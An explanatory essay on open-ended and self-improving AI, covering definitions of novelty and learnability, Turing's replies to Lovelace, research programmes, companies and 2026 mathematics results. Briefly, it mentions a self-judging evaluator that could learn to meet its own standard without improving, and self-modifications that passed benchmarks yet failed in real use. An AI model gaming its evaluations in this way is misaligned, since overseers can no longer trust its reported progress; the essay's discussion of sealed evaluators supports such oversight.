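# Open-ended artificial intelligence: can a system explore without limit?

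## How does open-ended AI differ from a fixed program?

Open-ended artificial intelligence is the attempt to build computer systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no set end point. An ordinary program does one job and stops. An open-ended system would keep producing things such as programs, game strategies or proofs, using what it had already made to make the next one. Researchers call anything such a system produces an *artifact*. The *observer* is whoever or whatever judges the artifacts. Roughly, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that are new to the observer and that the observer can learn from.

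The idea of open-endedness draws on examples from outside computing. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point to the natural systems that gave rise to life, the human brain, culture and technology. The term became prominent in the 1990s in artificial life, a field where researchers study simulated organisms that evolve inside computers.

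When people say that a system explores "without limit", they may mean that nothing in its design forces it to stop, that a particular observer never runs out of things to learn from it, or only that it was still running when the experimenters switched it off. These claims are very different. For example, a program that prints the whole numbers in order would never have to stop, given enough memory, but anyone who can count would soon have nothing left to learn from it.

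An example of a fixed program is one that sorts a list of names using bubble sort, a method that many programming students learn first. The program goes through the list, compares each name with the next one, and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. It repeats this from the front until it completes a whole pass without a swap. The programmer wrote every step and the stopping condition. Anyone can prove beforehand that the program will finish, because each swap removes exactly one out-of-order pair and a list of *n* names has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs. Ten names therefore need at most 45 swaps. There is also only one right answer, since ten different names have a single alphabetical order.

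### Looking for an answer

Much of AI works more loosely. The programmer describes what a good answer would look like and leaves the machine to find one. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave a toy example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. (It is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81.)

This small example shows the parts of any search. The *search space* is the set of all artifacts that the system could express, here the whole numbers from 51 to 199. The *evaluator* is the part that scores or checks an artifact, here a few lines of code that add a number's digits, square the sum and compare the result with the number. The *objective* is the score that the system tries to raise, which in this puzzle is just pass or fail. Turing compared searching in order with searching at random. A search in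 order has to test every number in any run of failures at the start, and this puzzle has thirty failures before 81. A random search doesn't need to remember which numbers have failed, but it sometimes tries the same number twice.

An *archive*, a store of earlier artifacts from which a system makes new ones, doesn't help with the puzzle, because learning that 80 fails brings nobody closer to 81. It does help with computer programs, because a program that half works can be modified into a better one. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Hughes and colleagues cite, evolves programs that represent new mathematical knowledge and relies on a language model to write the variations. That language model is a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. Hughes and colleagues see two uses for foundation models in open-ended search. The models can produce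 sensible variations on an existing artifact, whereas blind mutation mostly produces useless ones, and they have been trained on enough human writing to give some guide to what people find interesting.

Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". On that view, a learning program differs from the number puzzle mainly in the size of its search space, and the interesting question is which parts of the search the designer has fixed.

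### Four levels of what stays fixed

**Level 1: a hand-coded algorithm.** In bubble sort everything stays fixed except the list.

**Level 2: a learner.** *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that learned to play better than the man who wrote it after eight to ten hours of machine play. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of board features, such as who had more pieces. It learned by adjusting the weights. But Samuel had to fix the sign of the piece-advantage term himself. With the sign reversed, practice would have made the program better at "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. He regarded that sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. The program had no way to take up anything other than checkers.

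The same division applies to ordinary language model training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes the training signal (internet text, for example), the learning algorithm (the network's architecture and the method that adjusts its weights) and the resulting model. Training changes only the model. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for any observer who can also model those data, because the observer will eventually have nothing left to learn from the model. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker if the model is regularly retrained on new data or given new material in its prompt.

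**Level 3: a learner that makes its own tasks.** POET, a system from 2019, evolves simulated agents together with the terrains they must cross. It makes small random changes to the terrains, looks for challenging ones, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Some agents learned to cross terrains that agents trained directly on those terrains could not. The designers didn't list the tasks, but they did choose which features a terrain can have. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its agents can cross every terrain those features allow.

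The border with level 2 is blurry. Samuel's program could play both sides of the board, which he found especially useful early in learning. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, also trained against itself. In such *self-play*, each improvement makes the opponent stronger too, so the difficulty rises automatically while the rules of the game stay the same.

**Level 4: a system that can edit the procedure by which it improves.** EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, is an old example. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems, as pieces of code that it could generate, change and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) repeats an early criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who largely acted as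 the evaluator by interpreting the output and pruning the heuristics that led nowhere.

A notation from robotics makes the step up to level 4 exact. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, write Θ for a system's learned weights, H for the ordinary code around them, D for its stored experience and Φ for the procedure that improves it. Samuel's kind of learner then amounts to Θ′ = Φ(Θ; D), where the prime marks the next version: the weights change and Φ does not. At level 4, Φ is among the things that Φ changes:

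(Θ′, H′, Φ′) = Φ(Θ, H, Φ; D)

The next round runs Φ′ in place of Φ, and if Φ′ is a better improver, the gains can build on each other.

An AI system can rewrite its own code without being open-ended. Today's AI agents consist of a language model and a *harness*, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models* as the code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts and calls outside tools. Some agents rewrite their harness and keep the versions that score better. Zhou and colleagues find that the procedure for proposing and selecting those rewrites usually stays fixed, and that its quality limits how much the system can improve.

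*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows a classification from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, takes a harder line: improvement inside a fixed framework inevitably brings diminishing returns, and no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. "Inevitably" seems too strong to me-

rit acceptance without further argument. Biological evolution has run on mutation and selection from the start and has not obviously run dry, though it has also altered its own machinery along the way, sexual reproduction being the usual example.

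Designers also keep some parts of a level 4 system fixed. Zhou and colleagues point out that a checking stage that judged changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without improving, so they place a separate evaluator outside the system. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly bars improvement procedures from touching its sealed evaluator, held-out tasks, rule for releasing new versions or record of resources spent.

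| Level | Example | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand-coded algorithm | Bubble sort | Every step and the stopping rule | The list |
| 2. Learner | Samuel's checkers program | The game, the objective, the learning rule | The weights |
| 3. Learner that makes its own tasks | POET | The learning rule, the way of varying terrains, the features a terrain can have | The agents and their terrains |
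| 4. System that edits its own improvement procedure | EURISKO | The underlying machine and, largely, the human judge | The heuristics, as well as what they produce |

### Lovelace's objection

The best-known doubt about open-ended AI is older than the electronic computer. In 1842, Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account in French of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Ada Lovelace translated the account in 1843 and added long notes, in which she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her main worked example was a plan for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many areas of mathematics. The engine could keep producing these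 numbers for as long as someone ran it, but all of them would follow from a recipe that people already had.

*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) traces how the passage returned to attention. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had objected to the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, quoted Lovelace in a 1949 book. Turing thought Hartree had taken her words out of their historical context, and in 1950 he included "Lady Lovelace's Objection" among the arguments he set out to answer.

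Turing conceded that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could learn, and he did not blame her for not believing it. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns. He then turned to a sharper version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that when a mind grasps a fact, it immediately grasps all the fact's consequences.

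That answers a version of the objection that was still circulating in the 1960s. Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. This is true, but theorems are also logical consequences of axioms, and mathematicians still have to find them.

Surprise is a weak test of whether a system is open-ended, as one of Turing's own examples shows. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from the ones they had already seen. The program was fixed, yet an observer could be surprised by it forever and learn nothing, so researchers on open-endedness ask for more than unpredictability.

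Turing's better reply concerns learning. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He noted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) accepted that a working machine does what we order, but argued that this does not mean we know what our orders will lead to, any more than a gardener has to understand germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

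Turing did not think that just any kind of learning would do. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his view that arranging a machine's experiences so that it builds itself into a form intended from the start would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside. The objection still applies to a learner whose designer has chosen every lesson with the final result in mind.

### What "not bounded by its original algorithm" can mean

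People sometimes say that open-ended systems are not bounded by their original algorithm, which may or may not be true depending on which algorithm they mean. Samuel's program learned to play moves that no programmer wrote, so its behaviour went beyond the original code, but Samuel wrote the code that trained it, and that code never changed. At level 4, the training procedure can change as well. Even a program that rewrites every line of itself starts from a first version it didn't write and runs on a processor with a fixed set of instructions. That first version, the machine, the program's outside inputs and any random numbers it draws together determine the whole run.

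Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules do not change. The rules that learning alters are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In his earlier *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, to the London Mathematical Society, he imagined a machine whose instructions could modify themselves until they had "altered out of all recognition", while the machine still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps far more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

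Whether a self-rewriting system has a fixed algorithm depends partly on what we count as the algorithm. Such a system may run on an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries it out line by line. The system may edit its program file every hour, but it never edits the interpreter, so its algorithm changes only if we count the file as the algorithm. The machine is the same under either description, so the presence of a fixed layer cannot by itself settle whether the system will run out of new things to make.

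Changing the rules also doesn't guarantee that a system will stay active. Turing compared Lovelace's picture of a machine to a piano string that falls silent after the hammer strikes it. He also compared it to an atomic pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside starts a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they are given, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could, only "recitations tending to produce belief".

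## What counts as open-ended, and who decides?

A definition of open-endedness has to exclude both Turing's unpredictable Manchester program and the program that prints the whole numbers. Hughes and colleagues try to do this by asking how well an observer can predict what the system will make next.

Suppose a system produces one artifact at each time step. An observer who has seen the first *t* artifacts uses a statistical model to predict a later one, artifact *T*. A loss function compares the prediction with the real artifact and gives a loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), that is higher when the prediction is worse. One could estimate the average loss over the system's randomness, E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)], by running many identical copies of the system.

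*Novelty* concerns an observer whose knowledge stops at time *t*. Whichever future artifact we pick, a still later one must exist that this observer would predict worse on average:

for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

*Learnability* concerns a single artifact, *T*, and an observer who sees more and more of what came before it. Each longer history must improve the prediction:

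for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would make the later ones less surprising.

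The novelty condition doesn't require the losses to grow by much. Average losses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on would satisfy it, although they never reach 1.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both conditions. The first shows pure static. An observer can learn that every pattern of dots is equally likely, but no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static fails the novelty condition. The remaining uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that more information can't reduce it, unlike *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not yet knowing enough. On the second television, someone keeps switching to random channels, each with its own arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may bring something new, but the old channels give no clue to the next one, so a longer history doesn't generally help the observer predict it and the learnability condition fails.

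### A random walk passes the test

A walker starts at zero and tosses a fair coin every second, stepping forward one place on heads and back one on tails. The artifacts are the walker's positions, the observer knows the rule, and the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the real position.

Future steps average zero, so the best forecast is that the walker will be wherever it is now. The error is then the sum of the *T* − *t* steps still to come. Each step has a square of exactly 1, and the products of different steps average out to zero because the tosses are independent. This gives

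E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*

After ten tosses, the expected loss is 5 for the fifteenth position and 10 for the twentieth. If the observer waits until the fourteenth toss, the expected loss for the fifteenth position falls to 1. Positions further ahead are always harder to predict, and a longer history always improves the prediction, so the walk is permanently open-ended by this definition. But the walk is only a series of coin tosses, and the observer learns where the walker is without learning anything more about how it moves.

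Hughes and colleagues argue that taking the average removes aleatoric uncertainty in principle. This is true of television static, in that the noise adds the same constant to every loss. But in the random walk the noise accumulates, so the average loss grows.

Whether the walk is open-ended also depends on what the observer counts as an artifact and how they score forecasts. If the artifacts are the individual steps, the expected loss is always 1 and both conditions fail. If the artifacts are positions but the observer scores forecasts only as right or wrong, learnability fails, because the best chance of naming the exact position is one half whether it is one toss ahead or two. Hughes and colleagues also offer a version of the definition that replaces loss with the number of bits needed to encode an artifact. The walk satisfies that version on average, since an ideal code needs 1 bit for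 the position one toss ahead and 1.5 bits for the position two tosses ahead.

An appendix to the paper acknowledges that the learnability condition is strict and proposes a "weaker" one, which requires the probability that a longer history fails to reduce the loss to stay below some small number δ. For the random walk, this condition is harder to meet than the original. With one toss to go, the squared error is always 1. With two to go, it is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the extra toss of history fails to reduce the error half the time. The δ version therefore excludes the walk, but it would probably exclude many useful but noisy systems too.

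Subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss is a more promising repair. Hughes and colleagues suggest this as a practical aid, because an observer can only estimate the true average. For the random walk, all of *T* − *t* is noise, so the corrected loss is zero everywhere and the walk correctly fails both conditions. But it is hard to tell noise from a pattern that the observer hasn't found yet. The replies of Turing's Manchester program looked random, but anyone who worked out the program could have predicted every one.

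Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could throw away the system's real artifacts, invent its own and find those open-ended. Within that limit, the observer's interests enter the definition through the loss. The research student, for example, ignores a paper's font and attends to its method.

### Whose judgement, and for how long?

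The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and judges AlphaZero, a self-play program related to AlphaGo, by its win rate against that strategy. The oracle would never find anything new in AlphaZero's play. An average player would find the program's moves novel quite early in training, but eventually they would become too strange for the player to learn from. A strong professional could keep learning longer.

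A system can also be open-ended without having explored everything. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Training had brought these systems to superhuman play without uncovering those strategies.

Observers also have limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system *infinitely* open-ended for an observer if it stays open-ended however long the observer watches, and *finitely* open-ended if it stays open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example of a finitely open-ended system is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to plateau after about a month of training, which they take as its time horizon. They attribute the plateau to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

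Taken literally, the novelty condition can't hold over a finite period, because the last artifact before τ has no later one that could be harder to predict. "Finitely open-ended" must mean something looser, perhaps that harder-to-predict artifacts keep appearing until near the end, but Hughes and colleagues don't specify how near.

Limited memory can end open-endedness even while the supply of new material continues. Someone reading a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty would for a long time find the articles both surprising and learnable, since knowing one subject makes the next easier. Eventually, the reader would start to forget. A reader who no longer remembered what a derivative is would find the article on the chain rule harder. Learnability would fail because having read more would no longer make new articles easier to learn. If the person read only about a narrow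 subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, they would run out of new articles first, and novelty would fail instead.

The definition allows a system to be its own observer, so an AI system with a larger memory might go on finding its own output open-ended after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless give priority to human observers, both for safety and because people want artifacts that are valuable to them.

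### Rival definitions

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues counted more than 200 machine learning papers from 2022 that used the term "open-ended learning", and found that very few papers in the field tried to define it. Earlier definitions tended to combine several properties, such as autonomy, curiosity and the ability to form abstractions, whereas Sigaud and colleagues wanted to isolate a single property.

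Under one definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later produce something new to that observer. The number of distinct things must therefore grow without bound, because however many the process has produced, it will eventually produce another. A system that can express only a finite number of artifacts can't qualify.

This definition has no learnability condition, and it lets the observer decide what is new. Sigaud and colleagues point out that a naive observer could accept an agent that sets itself the goal of counting to ever higher numbers, or one that aims for speeds closer and closer to its maximum. They suggest using more demanding observers, or requiring the system to invent new kinds of goal as well as new goals of a given kind, though they admit that the new kinds could also be trivial. It is simpler to rule out counting under the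 definition in Hughes and colleagues, since anyone who knows the rule predicts each number with zero loss.

Artificial life researchers had already spent years studying what makes something new. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) distinguish processes that have no stopping point from processes that have no goal, since "end" can mean either. A system stuck in a repeating cycle never stops, though it has in effect finished, and a die roll has no goal but is over in a moment. After reviewing earlier definitions, they conclude that continual novelty is necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, while continual growth in complexity is sufficient but not necessary.

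They solve this by comparing each new thing with a scientist's model of the system, which describes what kinds of thing exist and how they can vary. A *meta-model* supplies the basic concepts for building such models. A novelty may fit the existing model, require a new model that uses the same concepts, or require new concepts. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) uses the same division under different names and illustrates it with simulated creatures that evolve.

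| Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | What has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Exploratory novelty | Nothing in the model | Limbs of a new length |
| Innovation | Expansive novelty | The model | Walking on legs, where creatures had only moved like snakes |
| Emergence | Transformational novelty | The meta-model | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

Banzhaf and colleagues don't count variation as open-ended, because every changing system produces it. Taylor does, because a finite space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to visit all the useful points within the lifetime of the universe. They also disagree about repeated appearances of a new level of organisation. In the earlier scheme of Banzhaf and colleagues, the first appearance is emergence and later ones are only innovation, because the meta-model already includes the concept by then. Taylor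 compares everything with the scientist's initial model, so later appearances still count as transformational. He does this because each one opens up further possibilities, as the first did.

The disagreement about variation is about whether "open-ended" should mean unlimited in principle or only inexhaustible in practice. Banzhaf and colleagues call these *theoretically* and *effectively* open-ended. They conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts can be theoretically open-ended, partly because building higher levels of organisation uses up parts quickly. If every unit consists of ten units from the level below, a single unit six levels up needs a million basic parts. A finite system can still be effectively open-ended while it has enough parts left for further innovation.

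*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the approach of Hughes and colleagues as behavioural because it is based only on a system's stream of output. The paper focuses more on whether a system can revise its own basic vocabulary, search space and standards of evaluation. A random walk shows that a system can pass the behavioural test without making such revisions, since its rule never changes.

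### Can anyone measure it?

If the most important novelties break the scientist's model, it is hard to see how the scientist could measure them. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, point out that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of thing they have specified in advance, which by definition excludes new kinds. Researchers usually get around this by defining an enormous space of possible things and starting the system in a small corner of it, which works until the system reaches the limits of the space.

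Susan Stepney, one of Banzhaf's co-authors, took the argument further with Simon Hickinbotham in 2023. They argued that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any current model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They tried several measures on eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which simulated molecules were in an arms race with parasites. They started with general measures but had to design others to fit what the runs had produced. They concluded that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind open-endedness and not simply try to quantify it. The same view appears in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025).

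Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness becomes objective once we choose an observer. If the observers we care about are people, we can test how well they predict the system. Hughes and colleagues also suggest using language models as judges, or training a prediction algorithm on the artifacts as they appear. *ROTATE* (2025) argues that its own method of training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates meets the definition.

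Observers may disagree about whether a system is open-ended, but Hughes and colleagues think that all reasonable ones might eventually converge. They have in mind observers whose predictions approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it is little help in a real experiment.

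The reply only partly succeeds, because it moves Stepney and Hickinbotham's problem from the list of entities to the choice of loss. An observer that learns can pick up new patterns without a list of them, but it still needs a loss fixed in advance. A loss that measures errors in limb length will never register the arrival of flight. A more general loss, such as the error in predicting every detail of the raw data, would register flight, but it would also register fonts and random walks.

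One clear case in which a longer history doesn't help is enough to refute learnability, provided that the experimenter can run enough copies of the system to estimate the averages. But no finite experiment can confirm or refute novelty over an unlimited future, because a harder artifact might always arrive later. To deal with the same problem, Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting how many different goals an agent has discovered over time, then extrapolating. They count the agent as open-ended if the curve grows even logarithmically, but not if it flattens towards a constant. Early in a run, though, these two kinds of curve can look much the same. Showing that a system is infinitely open-ended takes a proof, like the short one for the random walk.

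Some researchers now use a language model to judge what counts as open-ended. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of language-model agents that leave behind texts for others to use and build on. A separate "AI Anthropologist" interprets the records without feeding anything back into the world. Researchers then do not have to list every kind of behaviour beforehand, but the results depend on what the judging model can detect.

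### New, learnable and no better

Even a perfect measurement of novelty and learnability might miss what many AI researchers care about most, which is whether an agent gets better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing new and learnable behaviors without improving. For example, an agent would do this if it had one setting that drifted up and down like the random walk without affecting its performance.

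Sigaud and colleagues had already named this as the main limitation of their own definition, which does not imply any progress in what an agent can do. This may not be a fault for biologists, who have no obvious reason to insist on progress. Banzhaf and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Taylor that explicitly allows open-ended evolution without it. But the omission is serious for someone trying to build a more capable machine. Zhu and Van Roy include ability in their definition through the *bit-equivalent*, the amount of information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. Their definition therefore works only where someone has specified a reward.

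## Why do some researchers think advanced AI must be open-ended?

In most of the early artificial life work on open-endedness, researchers hoped to see an explosion of new and more complicated forms rather than to make machines more capable. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, tried to persuade AI researchers that the problem was theirs too. They described evolution on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm, which started with something like a bacterium and went on to produce photosynthesis, flight and the human brain. Since this process led to human intelligence, they thought a programmed version could be a prerequisite for AI, or at least a promising route to it. They also hoped that the process would be easier to write down than its products, because the rules that led to the brain may be fairly short even though the brain has trillions of connections.

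In 2017 nobody had written rules that would let a system explore without limit. Evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to candidate solutions and keep the better ones, usually found an answer or got stuck within a couple of days. Stanley and Lehman had invented novelty search, which selects for novelty instead of progress, but they expected even that to run out of new behaviors within days, because there are only so many interesting ways for a simulated robot to walk. In nature, a solution to one problem can create another. Trees evolved as one way to survive, and giraffes could then evolve to eat their leaves. Stanley and colleagues concluded that the most powerful open-ended system would have to generate new problems as well as new solutions.

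### From a grand challenge to a plan

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) turned the idea into a research programme. He thought most AI researchers were following a "manual" approach without saying so, in which they discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then fit them together. He listed more than fifty possible blocks and called the list very partial. Fitting them together might take a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, because a block that works well with some blocks can fail with others.

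Clune's alternative was an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much of this as possible. It would rest on three "pillars": searching automatically for network architectures, learning the learning algorithm, and generating environments to learn in. He considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three, and POET was his group's first attempt at it.

Clune thought AI-generating algorithms would probably beat the manual approach to general AI, though he was very unsure. He had two main reasons. First, computer vision researchers began by coding whole systems by hand, then designed only the features by hand, and from about 2012 let the machine learn everything. Second, evolution had already produced general intelligence from a simple algorithm. But evolution used what Clune called "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success doesn't show that people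 could do the same, and how to do it with less computation was an open question. Large language models have since blurred his division between the two approaches, because people designed their architecture by hand but most of what the models can do comes from training.

As these models grew, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argued in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that the bottleneck was no longer learning from data but "learning what data to learn from". A fixed dataset leaves things out and goes out of date. A virtual assistant that learned from one set of conversations would soon fall behind on news, products and slang.

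In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent collects its own experience, but the simulator still limits what it can encounter. NetHack, a dungeon game with varying levels, can offer only what its settings allow. Jiang and colleagues therefore wanted an outer loop that keeps seeking new data or altering the simulator, and an inner loop that learns from whatever the outer loop finds.

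They went further and claimed that a system which keeps becoming more general will eventually overtake any system that does not. By their definition, one model is more general than another if it can do more tasks while at least matching the other on everything the other can do. The claim doesn't follow from that definition, because a system can keep learning new tasks without ever learning the ones another system can do. An agent that learned a new board game every week would keep becoming more general, but it would never overtake a system that can drive a car unless it also learned to drive.

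Hughes and colleagues brought foundation models into the plan in 2024 and sketched four overlapping routes:

- **Reinforcement learning.** Agents set their own goals, while a foundation model inside the system stands in for the human observer and steers them towards what people would find interesting.
- **Self-improvement.** A model criticises and corrects its own output, or uses tools to test it, and so produces new knowledge to learn from.
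- **Task generation.** The system keeps making tasks that are hard for the agent but still within reach, perhaps on the live internet or in a simulator that is itself a learned model.
- **Evolutionary algorithms.** Language models vary text or code, as in FunSearch, and help to select the results.

Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, combines several of these. A language model sets it tasks, and it stores the skills that work in a library for later use.

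### Who is pursuing it?

Several of these researchers now work on the idea in companies. Hughes and colleagues were all at Google DeepMind when they published. One of them, Tim Rocktäschel, who also worked on the 2022 paper, co-founded the company Recursive with Clune and six others, according to The Next Web (2026). Recursive launched in May 2026 with $650 million. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes the company's announcement that self-improving AI, driven by open-ended algorithms, is the fastest path to superintelligence. Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as names for the same thing in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

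Recursive also writes on its home page that evolution and culture "have no ceiling and keep innovating forever", though nobody can have observed innovation continuing forever. Stanley and colleagues wrote more carefully in 2017 that evolution's several billion years of creativity are as close to never-ending as we are likely to see.

Stanley has led an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences since 2025. The company runs automated laboratories, so its researchers can test ideas on real materials and medicines. The team's nine members, including Lehman, don't all agree about how close they are to their goal. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Thomas Sheppard says AI has shown some "incremental or derivative creativity" but suspects that transformative creativity needs another breakthrough. Lehman sees no reason in principle why algorithms couldn't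 be prolifically creative, given what evolution has done without a brain.

Sakana AI has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement and describes its aim as "open-ended, adaptive architectures". It is unusually open about its failures so far, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is pursuing a related approach. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

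### The argument that superintelligence needs it

Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that open-endedness is necessary. Hughes and colleagues offer an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it must be able to make discoveries that no human can.
2. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset.
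3. Superhuman intelligence therefore needs an open-ended process, and training on fixed data alone will not supply one.

A machine could make superhuman discoveries without making them endlessly. If it settled a thousand questions that no human could and then found nothing more, it would still have been superhuman at those questions. Hughes and colleagues reply, in effect, that human societies build up knowledge by open-ended invention, so a machine that outdoes us on "a wide range of tasks" must do that too. This is reasonable if those tasks include carrying on research indefinitely. But then open-endedness is already part of what "superhuman" means, and the machine needs only as much of it as humanity has, which may or may not be infinite.

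The observer also changes partway through the argument. A superhuman machine has to go beyond what people can discover, but the observer who would stop finding anything new in a model trained on fixed data is one who can model its whole training set. No person can do that for a large language model, whose training set includes a large part of the internet. Hughes and colleagues accept that a foundation model may look open-ended to people if the field is broad enough. They respond that on narrower questions, such as those that require planning, the model struggles to produce solutions that are both new and correct. For human observers, the argument depends on this observation about the models of 2024, which could go out of date.

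Even an observer who had mastered the training data might not foresee what a model could do with them. Someone could know every published theorem and still not know which open conjectures are true. Hughes and colleagues come close to saying this when they concede that a model might recombine ideas in its prompt without limit, given some outside measure of validity. If a proof checker rejects a step in a model's proof and the model tries again using the error message, the result depends on the checker as well as the training data. Regular retraining also weakens the argument, because the new data include the model's own conversations with people. The argument is therefore strongest against a frozen model with nothing to check its work, and using a model that way is increasingly rare.

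The largest concession Hughes and colleagues make is that open-endedness is not strictly "essential", despite their title. Any superintelligence would have learned from some total body of data, which someone could in principle have collected beforehand. They claim only that nobody is likely to do so efficiently, because people rarely keep full records of how ideas and inventions develop. That forecast is plausible, but it is much weaker than a proof that open-endedness is necessary.

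### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

Hughes and colleagues also forecast that improvement from scaling up models on passively collected data "will soon plateau". Mathematics is a good place to test this forecast, because a proof can be new and is easier to check than most ideas.

There was no sign of one in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. TensorFeed reported that this was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training or search tools for the problem. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems, from sphere packing to group theory. Finding all ten took about $2,000 of computation at the company's public prices.

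The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved another 27% in special cases, and that 42% have a complete proof in the checking language Lean. Only 78 results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements in some other way, which is harder to attribute to lucky search. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

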